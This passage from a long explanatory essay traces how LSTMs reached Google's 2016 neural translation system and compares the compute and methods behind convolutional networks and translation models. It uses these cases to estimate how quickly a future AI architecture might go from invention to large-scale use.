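| Bahdanau and colleagues, with attention | One GPU, 111 hours | 26.8 |
| The same network with attention, trained for longer | One GPU, 252 hours | 28.5 |
| Sutskever and colleagues, one network | Eight GPUs, about 10 days | 30.6 |
| Sutskever and colleagues, five networks averaged | Eight GPUs, about 10 days each | 34.8 |
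| Best phrase-based system of 2014 | Not applicable | 37.0 |

With the same training time, attention raised the score by nine points. But the larger LSTM of Sutskever and colleagues did better without attention, so size could partly make up for the bottleneck. Of its 384 million parameters, about 320 million were in the word embeddings and the output layer, which covered 160,000 English and 80,000 French words, and 64 million were in the LSTMs. At the speed Sutskever and colleagues reported, training on a single GPU would have taken about a month.

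Rare words also limited the networks. Bahdanau's network had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words per language and replaced every other word with an "unknown" token. On sentences without unknown words, the network with attention scored 36.2 and the standard phrase-based system scored 35.6.

Lewis-Kraus writes that the 2014 LSTM did not work well on sentences longer than about seven words. But Sutskever and colleagues found no loss of quality up to 35 words and only a slight loss on the longest sentences.

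### The system Google built

By 2016, neural translation matched phrase-based systems on public tests but not on the much larger collections of text that companies used. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) attributed this gap to slow training and translation, poor handling of rare words, and a tendency to leave out parts of the source sentence. Most of the features they added address one of these problems.

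**More layers.** The system has eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, with 1,024 cells per layer. Plain stacks of LSTMs worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. Wu and colleagues therefore used residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output:

input to next layer = input to this layer + output of this layer

The error signal can pass back through the addition unchanged, much as it does through the LSTM's stored value, but it moves between layers instead of time steps.

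Google's system ran each layer on its own GPU. A layer that reads the sentence backwards must finish the whole sentence before the next layer can start, which would leave the next GPU idle. Only the lowest encoder layer therefore runs in both directions, although Smerity would have expected higher accuracy if they all did. The lowest decoder layer computes the attention weights, so work on the next word can start before the upper layers finish.

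The system breaks rare words into fragments called word pieces, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of up to 32,000, so "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud". This lets it spell out any word and copy names easily. Using single letters also handles rare words, but it makes the sequences much longer. On English to French, the letter version took five times as long to translate a sentence and had a BLEU score of 38.0, against 39.0 for word pieces.

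To choose its output, the program keeps several partial translations and extends the most promising ones, a method called beam search. Each extra word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so the method favours short translations. Wu and colleagues corrected for length and added a penalty for input words that had received little attention. Together these changes raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 on the sentences they used for tuning.

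Google trained its English-to-French system on the full public set of 36 million sentence pairs. Twelve copies of the network, each on eight GPUs, shared one set of weights. Training took about six days on the 96 GPUs, or 576 GPU-days, seven times as many as one of the 2014 LSTMs had needed. A single network scored 39.0 BLEU on the 2014 test, two points above the best phrase-based system. For English to German, with only 5 million training pairs, a single network scored 24.6, against 20.7 for the best phrase-based system.

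Google then tried reinforcement learning, which adjusted the model's weights to directly raise a score similar to BLEU. On English to French this added about one BLEU point, but human raters saw no improvement. On a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), their average score was 4.46 before the extra training and 4.44 after it. Google left this training out of the version for its own service.

Google's own collections of translated text were 100 to 1,000 times the size of the public ones. With that much data, the network no longer needed dropout. The ratings below are averages over 500 sentences per language pair, taken from Wikipedia and news sites.

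| Language pair | Phrase-based | Neural | Human translators | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

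Wu and colleagues summed this up as a 60% reduction in translation errors. The last column shows the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed, and nobody counted individual mistakes. From Chinese to English, for example, it closed 0.57 points of a 0.94-point gap. The test sentences were also short and isolated, and Le and Schuster warned that the system could still drop words and mistranslate names. Mike Schuster, who led the work, complained to Lewis-Kraus about a headline that called the translations indistinguishable from human ones.

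### Making it fast enough

In February 2016 the network took ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. Google added artificial delays to the old system to test how much slowdown users would notice. They noticed when a translation took eight times as long as usual, but not when it took five times as long. For heavily used languages such as French and Chinese, the team could accept almost no slowdown.

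One remedy was less precise arithmetic. Training used ordinary decimal numbers with many digits. For translation, the program converted each row of weights to whole numbers between −127 and 127, which fit in 8 bits:

whole number = round(127 × weight / largest weight in the row, ignoring signs)

Scaling a row of weights so that its largest value becomes 127 turns 0.5, −0.2 and 0.031 into 127, −51 and 8 after rounding. Converting the 8 back gives 0.0315, which is close enough to 0.031. In an LSTM, small errors can build up over many steps because each step adds to the stored values. The program therefore kept those values in 16 bits and limited them to between −1 and 1. Wu and colleagues introduced the limits gradually during training, and the network learned slightly better with them than without.

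The other remedy was the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip Google had designed for such low-precision multiplication. Jeff Dean, head of the Google Brain research group, had calculated that Google would need two or three times as many computers if everyone talked to their phones for three minutes a day. The chip's design was almost finished when the translation results of 2014 came out, so speech was a bigger reason for it than translation.

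*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017) describes the chip. Three of the paper's 76 authors, including Dean, also co-wrote the translation report. Yonghui Wu, the translation report's lead author, spent two months beside a hardware engineer finding out why the chips did not work properly.

Wu and colleagues timed the same network on 6,003 sentences. Each machine had two CPUs. One test added a GPU, and another added a TPU.

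| Hardware | Time | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors | 1,322 seconds | 31.20 |
| With a GPU | 3,028 seconds | 31.20 |
| With a TPU, low precision | 384 seconds | 31.21 |

The GPU was slowest, partly because the program had to move data between the card and the main computer for every word. The slow connection between the two had also hampered earlier work on graphics cards.

Zhifeng Chen, another of the engineers, told Lewis-Kraus that without TPUs the project "definitely wasn't going to work". The timings make this plausible for the whole service but less so for the first launch. At these speeds and with steady traffic, 18 million one-sentence translations a day from Chinese to English would have needed only about 46 ordinary machines, or 13 with TPUs. All of Google Translate handled 140 billion words a day, which at 20 words a sentence would have needed about 18,000 ordinary machines,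 or 5,000 with TPUs. These figures measure total capacity when many sentences are processed together. The time each user had to wait may have been a stricter limit.

### From paper to launch

Lewis-Kraus followed the team through 2016, and his article gives most of these dates.

| Date | Step | What the next step needed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Three papers on neural translation appear within about a week | Someone to adapt the method to Google's data |
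| Autumn 2015 | Wu and Chen join Schuster and take two months to reproduce the 2014 results in TensorFlow, Google's new software | Approval from the Translate team |
| February 2016 | Dean and a colleague propose the change to Macduff Hughes, the head of Translate | Proof on Google's own data |
| March 2016 | The new system beats the old one by 7 BLEU points on English to French, and Hughes stops all work on the old one | More staff and GPUs |
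| April 2016 | The team has grown from 3 people to more than 30, with 2,000 extra GPUs | Faster translation |
| May 2016 | The team concludes that it needs TPUs | Working chips and hundreds of experiments |
| 7 September 2016 | A tenth of users get the new system for Chinese to English | A check that it works |
| 27 September 2016 | Google announces that all Chinese-to-English translations use it | Networks for other languages |
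| November 2016 | The system covers English paired with eight languages | |

About 17 of the 24 months passed before Hughes heard the proposal, and for most of that time only a few people worked on the problem. Google launched the system seven months after committing to it. Hughes had guessed it would take three years, and Hinton had thought in 2014 that the follow-up work would take at least five.

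Software caused some of the early delay. The 2014 program was custom-written and did not run on TensorFlow, and its creators could not always explain why parts of it worked. GPUs were a smaller problem, since the team received the extra 2,000 ten days after asking for them. A company without that many to spare might have waited much longer.

### Baidu and Systran

He (2015), in *Baidu Translate*, reported that the Chinese search company Baidu had launched a neural system for Chinese-to-English translation on 20 May 2015. Google's followed sixteen months later. Wu Hua, a senior Baidu researcher, said in a Chinese news report that Baidu's launch came only eight months after the papers of September 2014, while statistical translation had taken about 15 years to reach an internet service (中新网, *吴华博士讲解百度机器翻译技术*, 2016).

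Baidu did not have Google's TPUs. It combined its neural network with its existing statistical system, and it also released a version that ran offline on phones. Neural translation could therefore reach users without TPUs, at least with a smaller network or an older system beside it. Baidu's encoder and decoder were described as recurrent networks, but the type of cell was not named, so its launch may not count as the LSTM's first large-scale use in translation.

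The translation company Systran announced its neural product on 30 August 2016 and launched it on 17 October, with applications due early the next year (SYSTRAN, 2016). *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Crego, Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes public demonstrations in 12 languages and 32 language pairs. Systran built the system, an LSTM network with attention, on free software from a Harvard research group. Training often took weeks, so the team tested ideas on sets of a million sentences, which took days. Systran could launch within a month of Google largely because researchers had published their methods and code.

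### A gap of nineteen years or two

Google launched its system nineteen years after the 1997 LSTM paper, but only two years after the encoder-decoder and attention papers. If the LSTM could not translate until those designs existed, the wait for them is separate from the time it took to adopt them.

Several facts support the shorter count. Researchers switched about as fast as companies did. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) notes that the only neural entry in the field's annual contest in 2015 lost to phrase-based systems, while most entries in 2017 were neural. The surrounding design also seems to have mattered more than the particular cell, since Bahdanau and colleagues used gated recurrent units instead of LSTMs. By 2021, transformers had largely replaced recurrent networks in the best translation systems, according to *Learning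 Domain Specific Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition through Machine Translation* (2021). The transformer, a 2017 design, keeps the encoder, decoder and attention but drops recurrence.

The idea of translating with neural networks predates 2014. Two groups tried it in 1997, the same year as the LSTM paper. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features* attributes their failure to a shortage of translated text and computing power. *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) dates the method's rise to when hardware could handle millions of parameters. Attention was a newer idea, but Sutskever and colleagues beat a standard phrase-based system without it.

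The fall in computing costs supports the hardware explanation for most of the period. If computing became ten times cheaper every five years, as Schmidhuber says, the ten-day training run of 2014 would have taken nearly 70 years on a similarly priced machine in 1997. Schuster remembered working in the 1990s with a neural network machine the size of a conference room that took weeks to do what a desktop computer could do in under an hour by 2016.

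In 2009 the same run would have taken about 100 days, which was slow but possible for a determined group. So up to five years of the wait may have been due to the missing design ideas and the small number of people looking for them. After 2014, Google took two years to turn a published method into a service, when it already had the money, the data, the GPUs and a suitable chip.

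## What the cases share and where they differ

Convolutional networks took 23 years to reach large-scale use on photographs, and LSTMs took 19 to reach Google's translation service. Each needed several things that became available at different times.

| Ingredient | Convolutional networks on photographs | LSTMs in translation |
|---|---|---|
| First trained version | 1989 | 1997 |
| Data | ImageNet, 2009 | Google's stock of translated text, by 2006 |
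| Hardware | Graphics cards programmable with CUDA, 2007 | The same cards, 2007; Google's TPU, 2015 |
| Training methods | ReLUs in deep networks, 2010; dropout, 2012 | Full gradient, 2005 |
| New architectural ideas | None that was essential | Forget gate, 2000; encoder-decoder and attention, 2014; residual connections, 2015 |
| Large-scale use | 2012 | 2016 |

Dropout, the last ingredient for recognizing photographs, appeared about three months before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. For translation, the encoder-decoder design and attention appeared two years before Google launched its neural translation system, and residual connections and the TPU appeared about one year before.

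Some ingredients came late only because researchers had no earlier use for them, so the order of arrival is a poor guide to what caused the delay. Dropout reduces overfitting in large networks, and few people could train large networks before graphics cards. Similarly, Wu and colleagues needed residual connections to train stacks of eight LSTM layers, which few people had the computing power to try. The encoder-decoder design is different, because researchers had wanted to translate with neural networks since at least 1997. Knowing how much computing each system needed helps show which ingredients could have come sooner.

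### How much arithmetic each system took

The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A multiply-add counts as two. Backpropagation's backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on one image costs about three forward passes. For LeNet-5 and AlexNet, the sums are:

LeNet-5: 400,000 multiply-adds × 60,000 images × 20 passes × 3 × 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹² FLOP

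AlexNet: 630 million multiply-adds × 1.2 million images × 90 passes × 3 × 2 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI systems, lists 2.8 × 10¹² for LeNet-5, almost the same. For AlexNet, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used a re-implementation with 770 million multiply-adds per image, which brings the total to 5.3 × 10¹⁷. (Its appendix lists half that number because it counts a multiply-add as one operation, and it also gives the wrong unit.) This total is plausible given the hardware. Epoch AI puts the top speed of a GTX 580 at 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP a second, so two cards could have done at most 1.5 × 10¹⁸ in five and a half days, and AlexNet would have used about a third of that.

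Nobody published a count of operations for Google's translation system, but its hardware and training time give an estimate:

96 GPUs × 6 days × 86,400 seconds × 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP a second ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, gives the same total and uses the same speed for each GPU. This method counts the arithmetic the chips could have done, so it overstates the total if they were sometimes idle. By the same method, AlexNet comes to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the translation system took about 90 times as many. The estimate also covers only one English-to-French network trained on public data. Google trained the networks behind the service on far more text and for more steps, so they probably needed much more arithmetic.

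By then, both architectures used millions of times as much computation as their early versions. The zip code reader of 1989 needed about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP by the same counting rule, so AlexNet used about six million times as much. Epoch AI lists 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP for the 1997 LSTM, which makes the translation system's total about four million times as large. The longest 1997 task whose length is easy to work out took only about 2 × 10¹² FLOP, so the true factor may be higher.

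### The same runs on older computers

LeNet-5 took two to three days to train, which works out to about 13 million FLOP a second. At that speed, AlexNet would have taken 1,000 to 1,300 years. The processor ran at 200 MHz, so it was completing only one operation every 15 clock cycles. A perfectly efficient program, completing one operation per cycle, would have cut AlexNet's training time to 65 to 85 years. The thousand-year estimate therefore reflects the inefficiency of 1998 software as well as the speed of the chip, but training AlexNet on one such processor was impractical either way.

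The speed of a 2005 machine is a rough estimate. Simard's group at Microsoft described the computers of 2003 as about 30 times as fast as those used for the older digit results. At Schmidhuber's rate of a tenfold gain every five years, a 2005 machine would be about 75 times as fast as the older computers, or a billion FLOP a second. The table also includes an ideal cluster of 1,000 such machines that lose no time exchanging data.

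| Training run | FLOP | One processor, 1998 | One processor, 2005 | 1,000 processors, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 3 × 10¹² | 2 to 3 days | 50 minutes | 3 seconds |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1,200 years | 16 years | 6 days |
| LSTM translator of 2014 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 95,000 years | 1,300 years | 15 months |
| Google's translation system of 2016 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 330,000 years | 4,400 years | 4.4 years |

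Schmidhuber's rate alone gives a much shorter time for the 2014 translator, about 70 years on a 1997 machine of the same price. The two estimates differ so much partly because eight GPUs cost far more than one workstation, and partly because graphics cards improved faster than the long-run trend. Both estimates are less reliable for older machines.

Photographs and translation differ more clearly in the computing power they needed. In 2005, a large company could have trained AlexNet on a cluster of ordinary processors if it had known how, but the same cluster could not have trained the translation systems. Communication between processors would have slowed AlexNet's training, but even at a tenth of the cluster's ideal speed, it would have taken two months.

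Real clusters were wasteful. Hooker cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics cards. Google's method for splitting training across many machines also dates from 2012, so a team in 2005 would have had to invent its own.

By 2012, chips could support much larger training runs than anyone attempted. Epoch AI simulated the largest run that GTX 580 cards could have completed in three months while working at over 80% of their top speed. It came to 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the run for GPT-4 in 2023 and some 200 million times the size of AlexNet's. It would have taken 16 million cards, at a cost of about $5 billion. Some inputs to the simulation are guesses, such as how quickly the cards could exchange data, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion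 is safe. Nobody had the software or the training data for such a run, and the Toronto group that trained AlexNet was limited by what two students could afford.

Computing power also explains little of the delay in translation after 2012. Training Google's 2016 network would have taken a single GTX 580 graphics card about 1,000 days at full speed, or 100 cards about ten days. At the $300 each that Epoch AI assumes, 100 cards would have cost $30,000. Even at a third of their top speed, they could have trained the network in a month.

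Before 2010, researchers did not use all the computing power available to them. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of more than 100 well-known systems. Training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, close to the rate at which chips improved, and about every six months after that. At the old pace, the field would have reached AlexNet's level around 2030, though that date is very rough because the early trend rests on only 19 systems. Chips kept improving at much the same rate after 2010, but researchers moved to parallel hardware and spent more on each run.

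### Could it have happened sooner?

Hooker blames hardware for what she calls the lost decades, and she explains why specialized chips did not solve the problem earlier. Researchers argued in the early 1980s that neural networks needed massive parallelism, and several groups built parallel machines over the next decade. Most of these machines suited the logic programs that dominated AI at the time. Others suited neural networks but had no consumer market to pay for new versions. Graphics cards succeeded because video game players paid for their development.

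She adds that software held the field back too. Students of AI learned Lisp and Prolog, languages designed for logic, and most people working on neural networks had to write low-level code until packages such as Lush and Torch appeared in 2002. This part of the argument is weaker, because Lush grew out of the software that LeCun's group had long used at Bell Labs.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* calls the hardware account "obviously an incomplete explanation". It also points to cheap data from the internet, accumulated training tricks, and mistaken beliefs. Many researchers thought deep networks were too hard to train and networks with very many weights were bound to overfit. The belief about overfitting came from misapplying the same kind of theory that made support vector machines attractive, and it kept researchers working with small networks.

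The cheque reader is also awkward for Hooker, because it succeeded commercially on ordinary processors.

The pseudonymous essayist gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, makes a stronger claim, that the field could not have started decades earlier. Good results would have justified buying more computers, and someone with the right techniques could have produced such results years earlier on existing supercomputers. But finding the techniques took many failed experiments, and nobody would pay to run those on a supercomputer. Progress had to wait until hardware was cheap enough for people with almost no funding to fail repeatedly. The results became undeniable once one graphics card was enough to set records.

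The argument also explains why neural networks looked bad in the meantime. When data and computing power are limited, a researcher can always do better by building human knowledge into a program. Methods that improve most with scale therefore do worse in early comparisons, receive little funding and stay behind. gwern thinks that having convolution in the 1970s or backpropagation in the 1950s would have sped up progress only slightly, because there was not enough computing power to use them.

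AlexNet fits this account closely. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network, enough time for at most 60 full six-day runs. The imaginary cluster of 2005 would also have taken six days per run, so the same experiments would have occupied 1,000 computers for a year, and no company would have lent that many to a student with an unfashionable idea.

The Lugano group was setting records with single graphics cards in 2010 and 2011, but most vision researchers did not switch until a network won on ImageNet. Cheap hardware was not enough to persuade them without a result on a test they respected. The LSTM's history is harder to reconcile with gwern's view. The forget gate of 2000 and CTC, the 2006 method for training on transcripts without timing, ran on the computers of their day and did not need thousands of experiments. Researchers could probably have found both sooner,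 but only a few people were looking.

Karpathy credits the leap of 2012 to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, built Google's image search and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and wrote CUDA, rather than to the inventors or any single machine. He sees AlexNet as the final assembly of parts that already existed. When he asked what could have brought it forward by ten years, he found no single answer beyond supporting organisations that improve shared tools. Translation also depended on engineering work. Google's engineers spent two months reproducing published results in a new software package before they could improve on them. Karpathy's account describes the general pace well, but it does not explain why the Lugano group, which had the same tools, did not enter ImageNet in 2011.

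Against all of them stands the fact that much of the infrastructure was ready early. Google opened its image search in 2001 and Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005, eleven and seven years before AlexNet. Labelling was also less of an obstacle than the history of ImageNet suggests. The estimate of 19 years of nonstop work was for 40,000 categories, and AlexNet's contest used 1,000:

1,000 categories × 10,000 candidate images × 3 checks ÷ 2 checks a second = 15 million seconds

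This is about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person. Two checks a second is optimistic, but even at a quarter of that speed a small team could have finished in a year. A laboratory with a modest budget could have built the contest's dataset soon after 2001. Nobody did, probably because the methods of the time would have gained little from it. The lack of data, like the lack of experiments, was partly a result of disbelief.

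### What better methods saved

Comparing how much computation old and new methods need for the same result gives some idea of how much the missing methods mattered. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of image networks published from 2012 to 2019 and stopped each one when it matched AlexNet's accuracy. The most efficient, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. They estimated that hardware became about 11 times as efficient over the same period.

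Most of the saving came from faster learning. EfficientNet-b0 needed 4 passes through the photographs instead of 90, and each pass took half as much arithmetic. Hernandez and Brown credited the gains to several ideas, including residual connections, a training aid called batch normalisation, layers with fewer connections, and better choices of network size.

The factor of 44 is sensitive to small decisions. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the saving to a factor of 30. Some of the gain also came from training methods rather than architecture. Hernandez and Brown kept AlexNet's original abrupt changes in learning rate but used smooth ones for the newer networks, which often made the newer networks two to four times as efficient. Newer designs did not always need less computing. VGG-11, from 2014, ended up more accurate than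 AlexNet but took 38% more arithmetic to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

They also argued that 44 probably understates progress, because it starts from AlexNet. That figure leaves out how much more computing the methods before 2012 would have needed to reach the same accuracy, which is hard to measure.

With EfficientNet's design and training recipe, the 2005 processor alone could have matched AlexNet in about five months, and a hundred 1998 processors could have matched it in about three and a half. By this estimate, ignorance of better methods held back image recognition almost as much as slow computers did.

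But a program found EfficientNet's basic design by trying out many alternatives, and the factor of 44 leaves out the computation used in that search. Someone in 1998 would have needed the computers of 2019 to find a design efficient enough for the computers of 1998. This supports gwern's argument. *Ten Hard Problems* cites a related result by Arora and Zhang. Starting from the best practice of 2011, they fitted the full recipe for a network with 95% accuracy on ImageNet into 1,032 bits, about as much as a sentence of text. The missing knowledge was short, but researchers had no way to find it without a lot of computation.

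Efficiency improved even faster in translation. According to Hernandez and Brown, the transformer of 2017 needed 61 times less computing than the 2014 LSTM to translate equally well, and 9 times less than Google's system of 2016. At that ratio, a transformer as good as the 2014 LSTM would have needed 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of chip capacity, less than half the capacity of AlexNet's two cards over their training run. If the network had fitted in the cards' memory, two students could have trained it on them in 2012 in under a week.

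### Architecture or training methods?

The transformer's advantage may come from its architecture or from the training methods that arrived with it. Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Best of Both Worlds* by giving an LSTM translator the newer methods. The team included engineers from Google's 2016 system and two of the transformer's creators, so it had no obvious reason to favour either design. They started from the 2016 system, made every encoder layer bidirectional, and added features that had since become common, including layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and attention with several sets of weights at once.

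| System | English to French, BLEU | English to German, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system of 2016 | 38.95 | 24.67 |
| Large transformer | 40.73 | 27.94 |
| LSTM system with newer methods | 41.00 | 28.49 |

The improved LSTM slightly beat the transformer on both language pairs, with about the same number of weights and 10% less arithmetic per sentence. But on English to French, it needed twice as many GPUs to train in the same five days, because an LSTM has to process words in order and leaves much of a parallel chip idle. Better methods had closed the gap in quality, and the transformer's remaining advantage was its better fit with parallel hardware.

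Other studies find a much larger difference, which grows with scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) separated advances that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of computing. They put the transformer in the second group and estimated that it was 20 to 50 times as efficient as its predecessors. That range probably overstates the architecture's advantage, because it comes from comparing single transformers with groups of several convolutional translators averaged together, which multiplies the computing needed to train the convolutional systems. The same results include a single copy of Google's 2016 LSTM system, and the transformer is about six or seven times as efficient as that.

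*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared LSTMs with transformers. Both were trained to predict the next word in web text, at sizes from 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 30 million, and the study measured how much computing each needed to reach the same quality. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. Extending the trend to the amount of computing typical of notable models in 2017 gave a factor of about 77.

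Most of the smaller inventions since 2017, such as new activation functions, helped equally at every scale, and together they improved efficiency less than tenfold. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale and about 3,400-fold at the scale used in 2023. Most of the 3,400-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM.

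The factor of 77 is an extrapolation, and Gundlach and colleagues warned that better settings might improve the LSTM's results, since few people have studied how LSTMs behave as they grow. Their LSTM also had one layer and no attention, while Chen's, with 14 layers and attention, performed comparably to the transformer at far larger scale. The tasks differ, but these results suggest that much of the transformer's advantage in Gundlach's test came from attention, which an LSTM can also use.

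At very small scale, LSTMs may even be better than transformers. Sanderson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, which found that small LSTMs were more efficient than small transformers. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, cites the same study, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

If an architecture's advantage appears only at large scale, researchers with small computers can't see it. In 1998 the convolutional network LeNet-5 only matched the best support vector machine at recognizing digits. It was 2012 before a much larger one, AlexNet, beat the best hand-designed system by ten percentage points. Some of the disbelief of the late 1990s may therefore have come from the limited evidence available then, not from prejudice.

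### How long each wait had to be

The calculations above give rough estimates of how early each result could have come if researchers had known the methods in advance. The dates for 1,000 processors assume that a company would have been willing to lend the processors.

| What researchers know, and their hardware | Photographs, at AlexNet's level | Translation, at the level of the 2014 LSTM |
|---|---|---|
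| What happened | 2012 | 2014 |
| Methods of 2012 and 2014, up to eight gaming cards | About 2010 | About 2010 |
| Methods of 2012 and 2014, 1,000 processors | About 2005 to 2007 | About 2008 |
| Methods of 2019 and 2017, 1,000 processors | About 2001, once the web made pictures easy to collect | About 2002 |

Each date could easily be wrong by two or three years. The last row shows the most that could have been achieved with knowledge alone, and it is unrealistic because nobody could have found those methods without later computers.

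Convolutional networks took so long to succeed on photographs mostly because computing power was too expensive. The architecture was ready in 1989 and changed little. Until about 2005, no neural network researcher could plausibly have raised enough money to train AlexNet, which accounts for about 16 of the 23 years. From 2005 to 2009 a large company could have done it, and the main obstacles were disbelief and the lack of a suitable dataset. In the last three years, researchers built the dataset into a respected test, found dropout, and wrote fast code. The lack of good training methods probably added two or three years, though these methods made the difference between matching the older systems and beating them. This judgement is weakest for the middle period, because a dataset built in 2002 might have drawn people and money into the field and shortened the rest of the wait.

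Missing ideas explain more of the delay for LSTMs in translation than for convolutional networks. Insufficient computing power accounts for roughly 11 of the 19 years, up to about 2008. For about six years after that, the hardware was good enough but nobody had published a working encoder-decoder. Engineering at Google took the other two years. The split between computing and ideas is uncertain because a better architecture needs less computing. If someone had invented the transformer first, the hardware of the early 2000s might have been enough, and the share of the wait due to ideas would rise from about a third to more than half.

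Speech falls between the two. The 2014 network with 13 million weights took at most about 11 machine-years to train on ordinary processors, far less than the translation networks. The strength of existing recognisers and the nine years before anyone devised CTC slowed the LSTM's progress in speech at least as much as a lack of computing power did.

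## What the gaps imply for a future architecture

Some researchers think that large language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. On this view, AI becomes truly dangerous only after someone invents a new architecture. The gaps then look reassuring, because convolutional networks took 23 years to reach large-scale use and LSTMs took 19, so the world should get about two decades of warning.

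In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) expects a successor to language models eventually, but thinks it extremely unlikely that one could go from conception to working AGI within seven years. Replying to a critic, Bouchard counted 41 years from backpropagation in 1970 to AlexNet, and admitted that such counts depend on where they start and end. LeCun, who wants to replace language models with his own design, said in 2024 that this route to human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more.

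### Alexander's reply

In his essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants that AGI may need a new architecture and denies that this puts it far off. He estimates when a successor will arrive with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. His numbers fit this version of it:

chance of a successor within t years = t / (T + t)

Language models built on transformers are nine years old, so the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Deep learning, which he dates to 2010, is sixteen years old, so the formula gives a 25% chance of something as big within about five years. A rule that uses only one number can't be very reliable, but in 2006 it would have given even odds of a successor to the LSTM by 2015, and the transformer came in 2017.

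Lindy's Law covers only the wait for an invention, while the gaps measure the time from invention to large-scale use. For that period, Alexander relies on his point that most of the transformer's five-year wait was spent scaling up, which the laboratories have now done.

The figures on computing power support him. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025, 17 times as many as two years earlier. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These numbers are rough, because developers rarely disclose their chips. Epoch AI often has to estimate them from electricity use and spending, according to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). OpenAI's true figure could be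 anywhere from 1.25 to 2.2 million.

A comparison with the old systems shows how much has changed. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives a monthly capacity for a single site. GPT-4, a 2023 language model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the site's speed is at least:

20 × 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 2.6 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second

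Training Google's 2016 translation network took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which that site could perform in about one second. A real training run would take longer because each step has to wait for the one before, but the amount of arithmetic is no longer an obstacle.

Computing power accounted for roughly 16 of the 23 years for photographs and 11 of the 19 for translation, which leaves seven and eight years. Six of the remaining eight years for translation were spent waiting for the encoder-decoder design, so only two are left if we count from when the whole design existed. Alexander is therefore right that most of the decades-long delay disappears, but these cases suggest a wait of two to eight years rather than none.

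### Would the laboratories switch?

Alexander also expects the big laboratories to ignore new architectures as long as language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he thinks they will spend a few confused months trying whatever proposals already exist, then resume scaling.

In image recognition, the older methods had stopped improving by 2012, and researchers switched within one or two years of AlexNet's win. But no convolutional network competed with the hand-designed methods in 2011, although the Lugano group had the necessary software and graphics cards. When existing methods stall, researchers may still be slow to try the right alternative. In speech recognition, by contrast, engineers kept the old systems in use by replacing one component with a feedforward network around 2012.

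Alexander's readers on Astral Codex Ten disagreed about how much the laboratories are holding back. Their discussion centred on continual learning, the ability to keep updating a network's weights after its release, which today's models lack. One reader thought the obstacles were mostly practical. A laboratory that releases a new model every few months gains little from one that learns slowly on the job, and a customer whose copy had learned its business would have to start again with each upgrade. Another replied that companies were surely working on every available route already, and mentioned the start-up of Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators. The laboratories could move quickly once they had a reason to if the first reader is right, but if the second is right, they have been looking for some time and the missing idea is hard to find.

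### Byrnes's stronger claim

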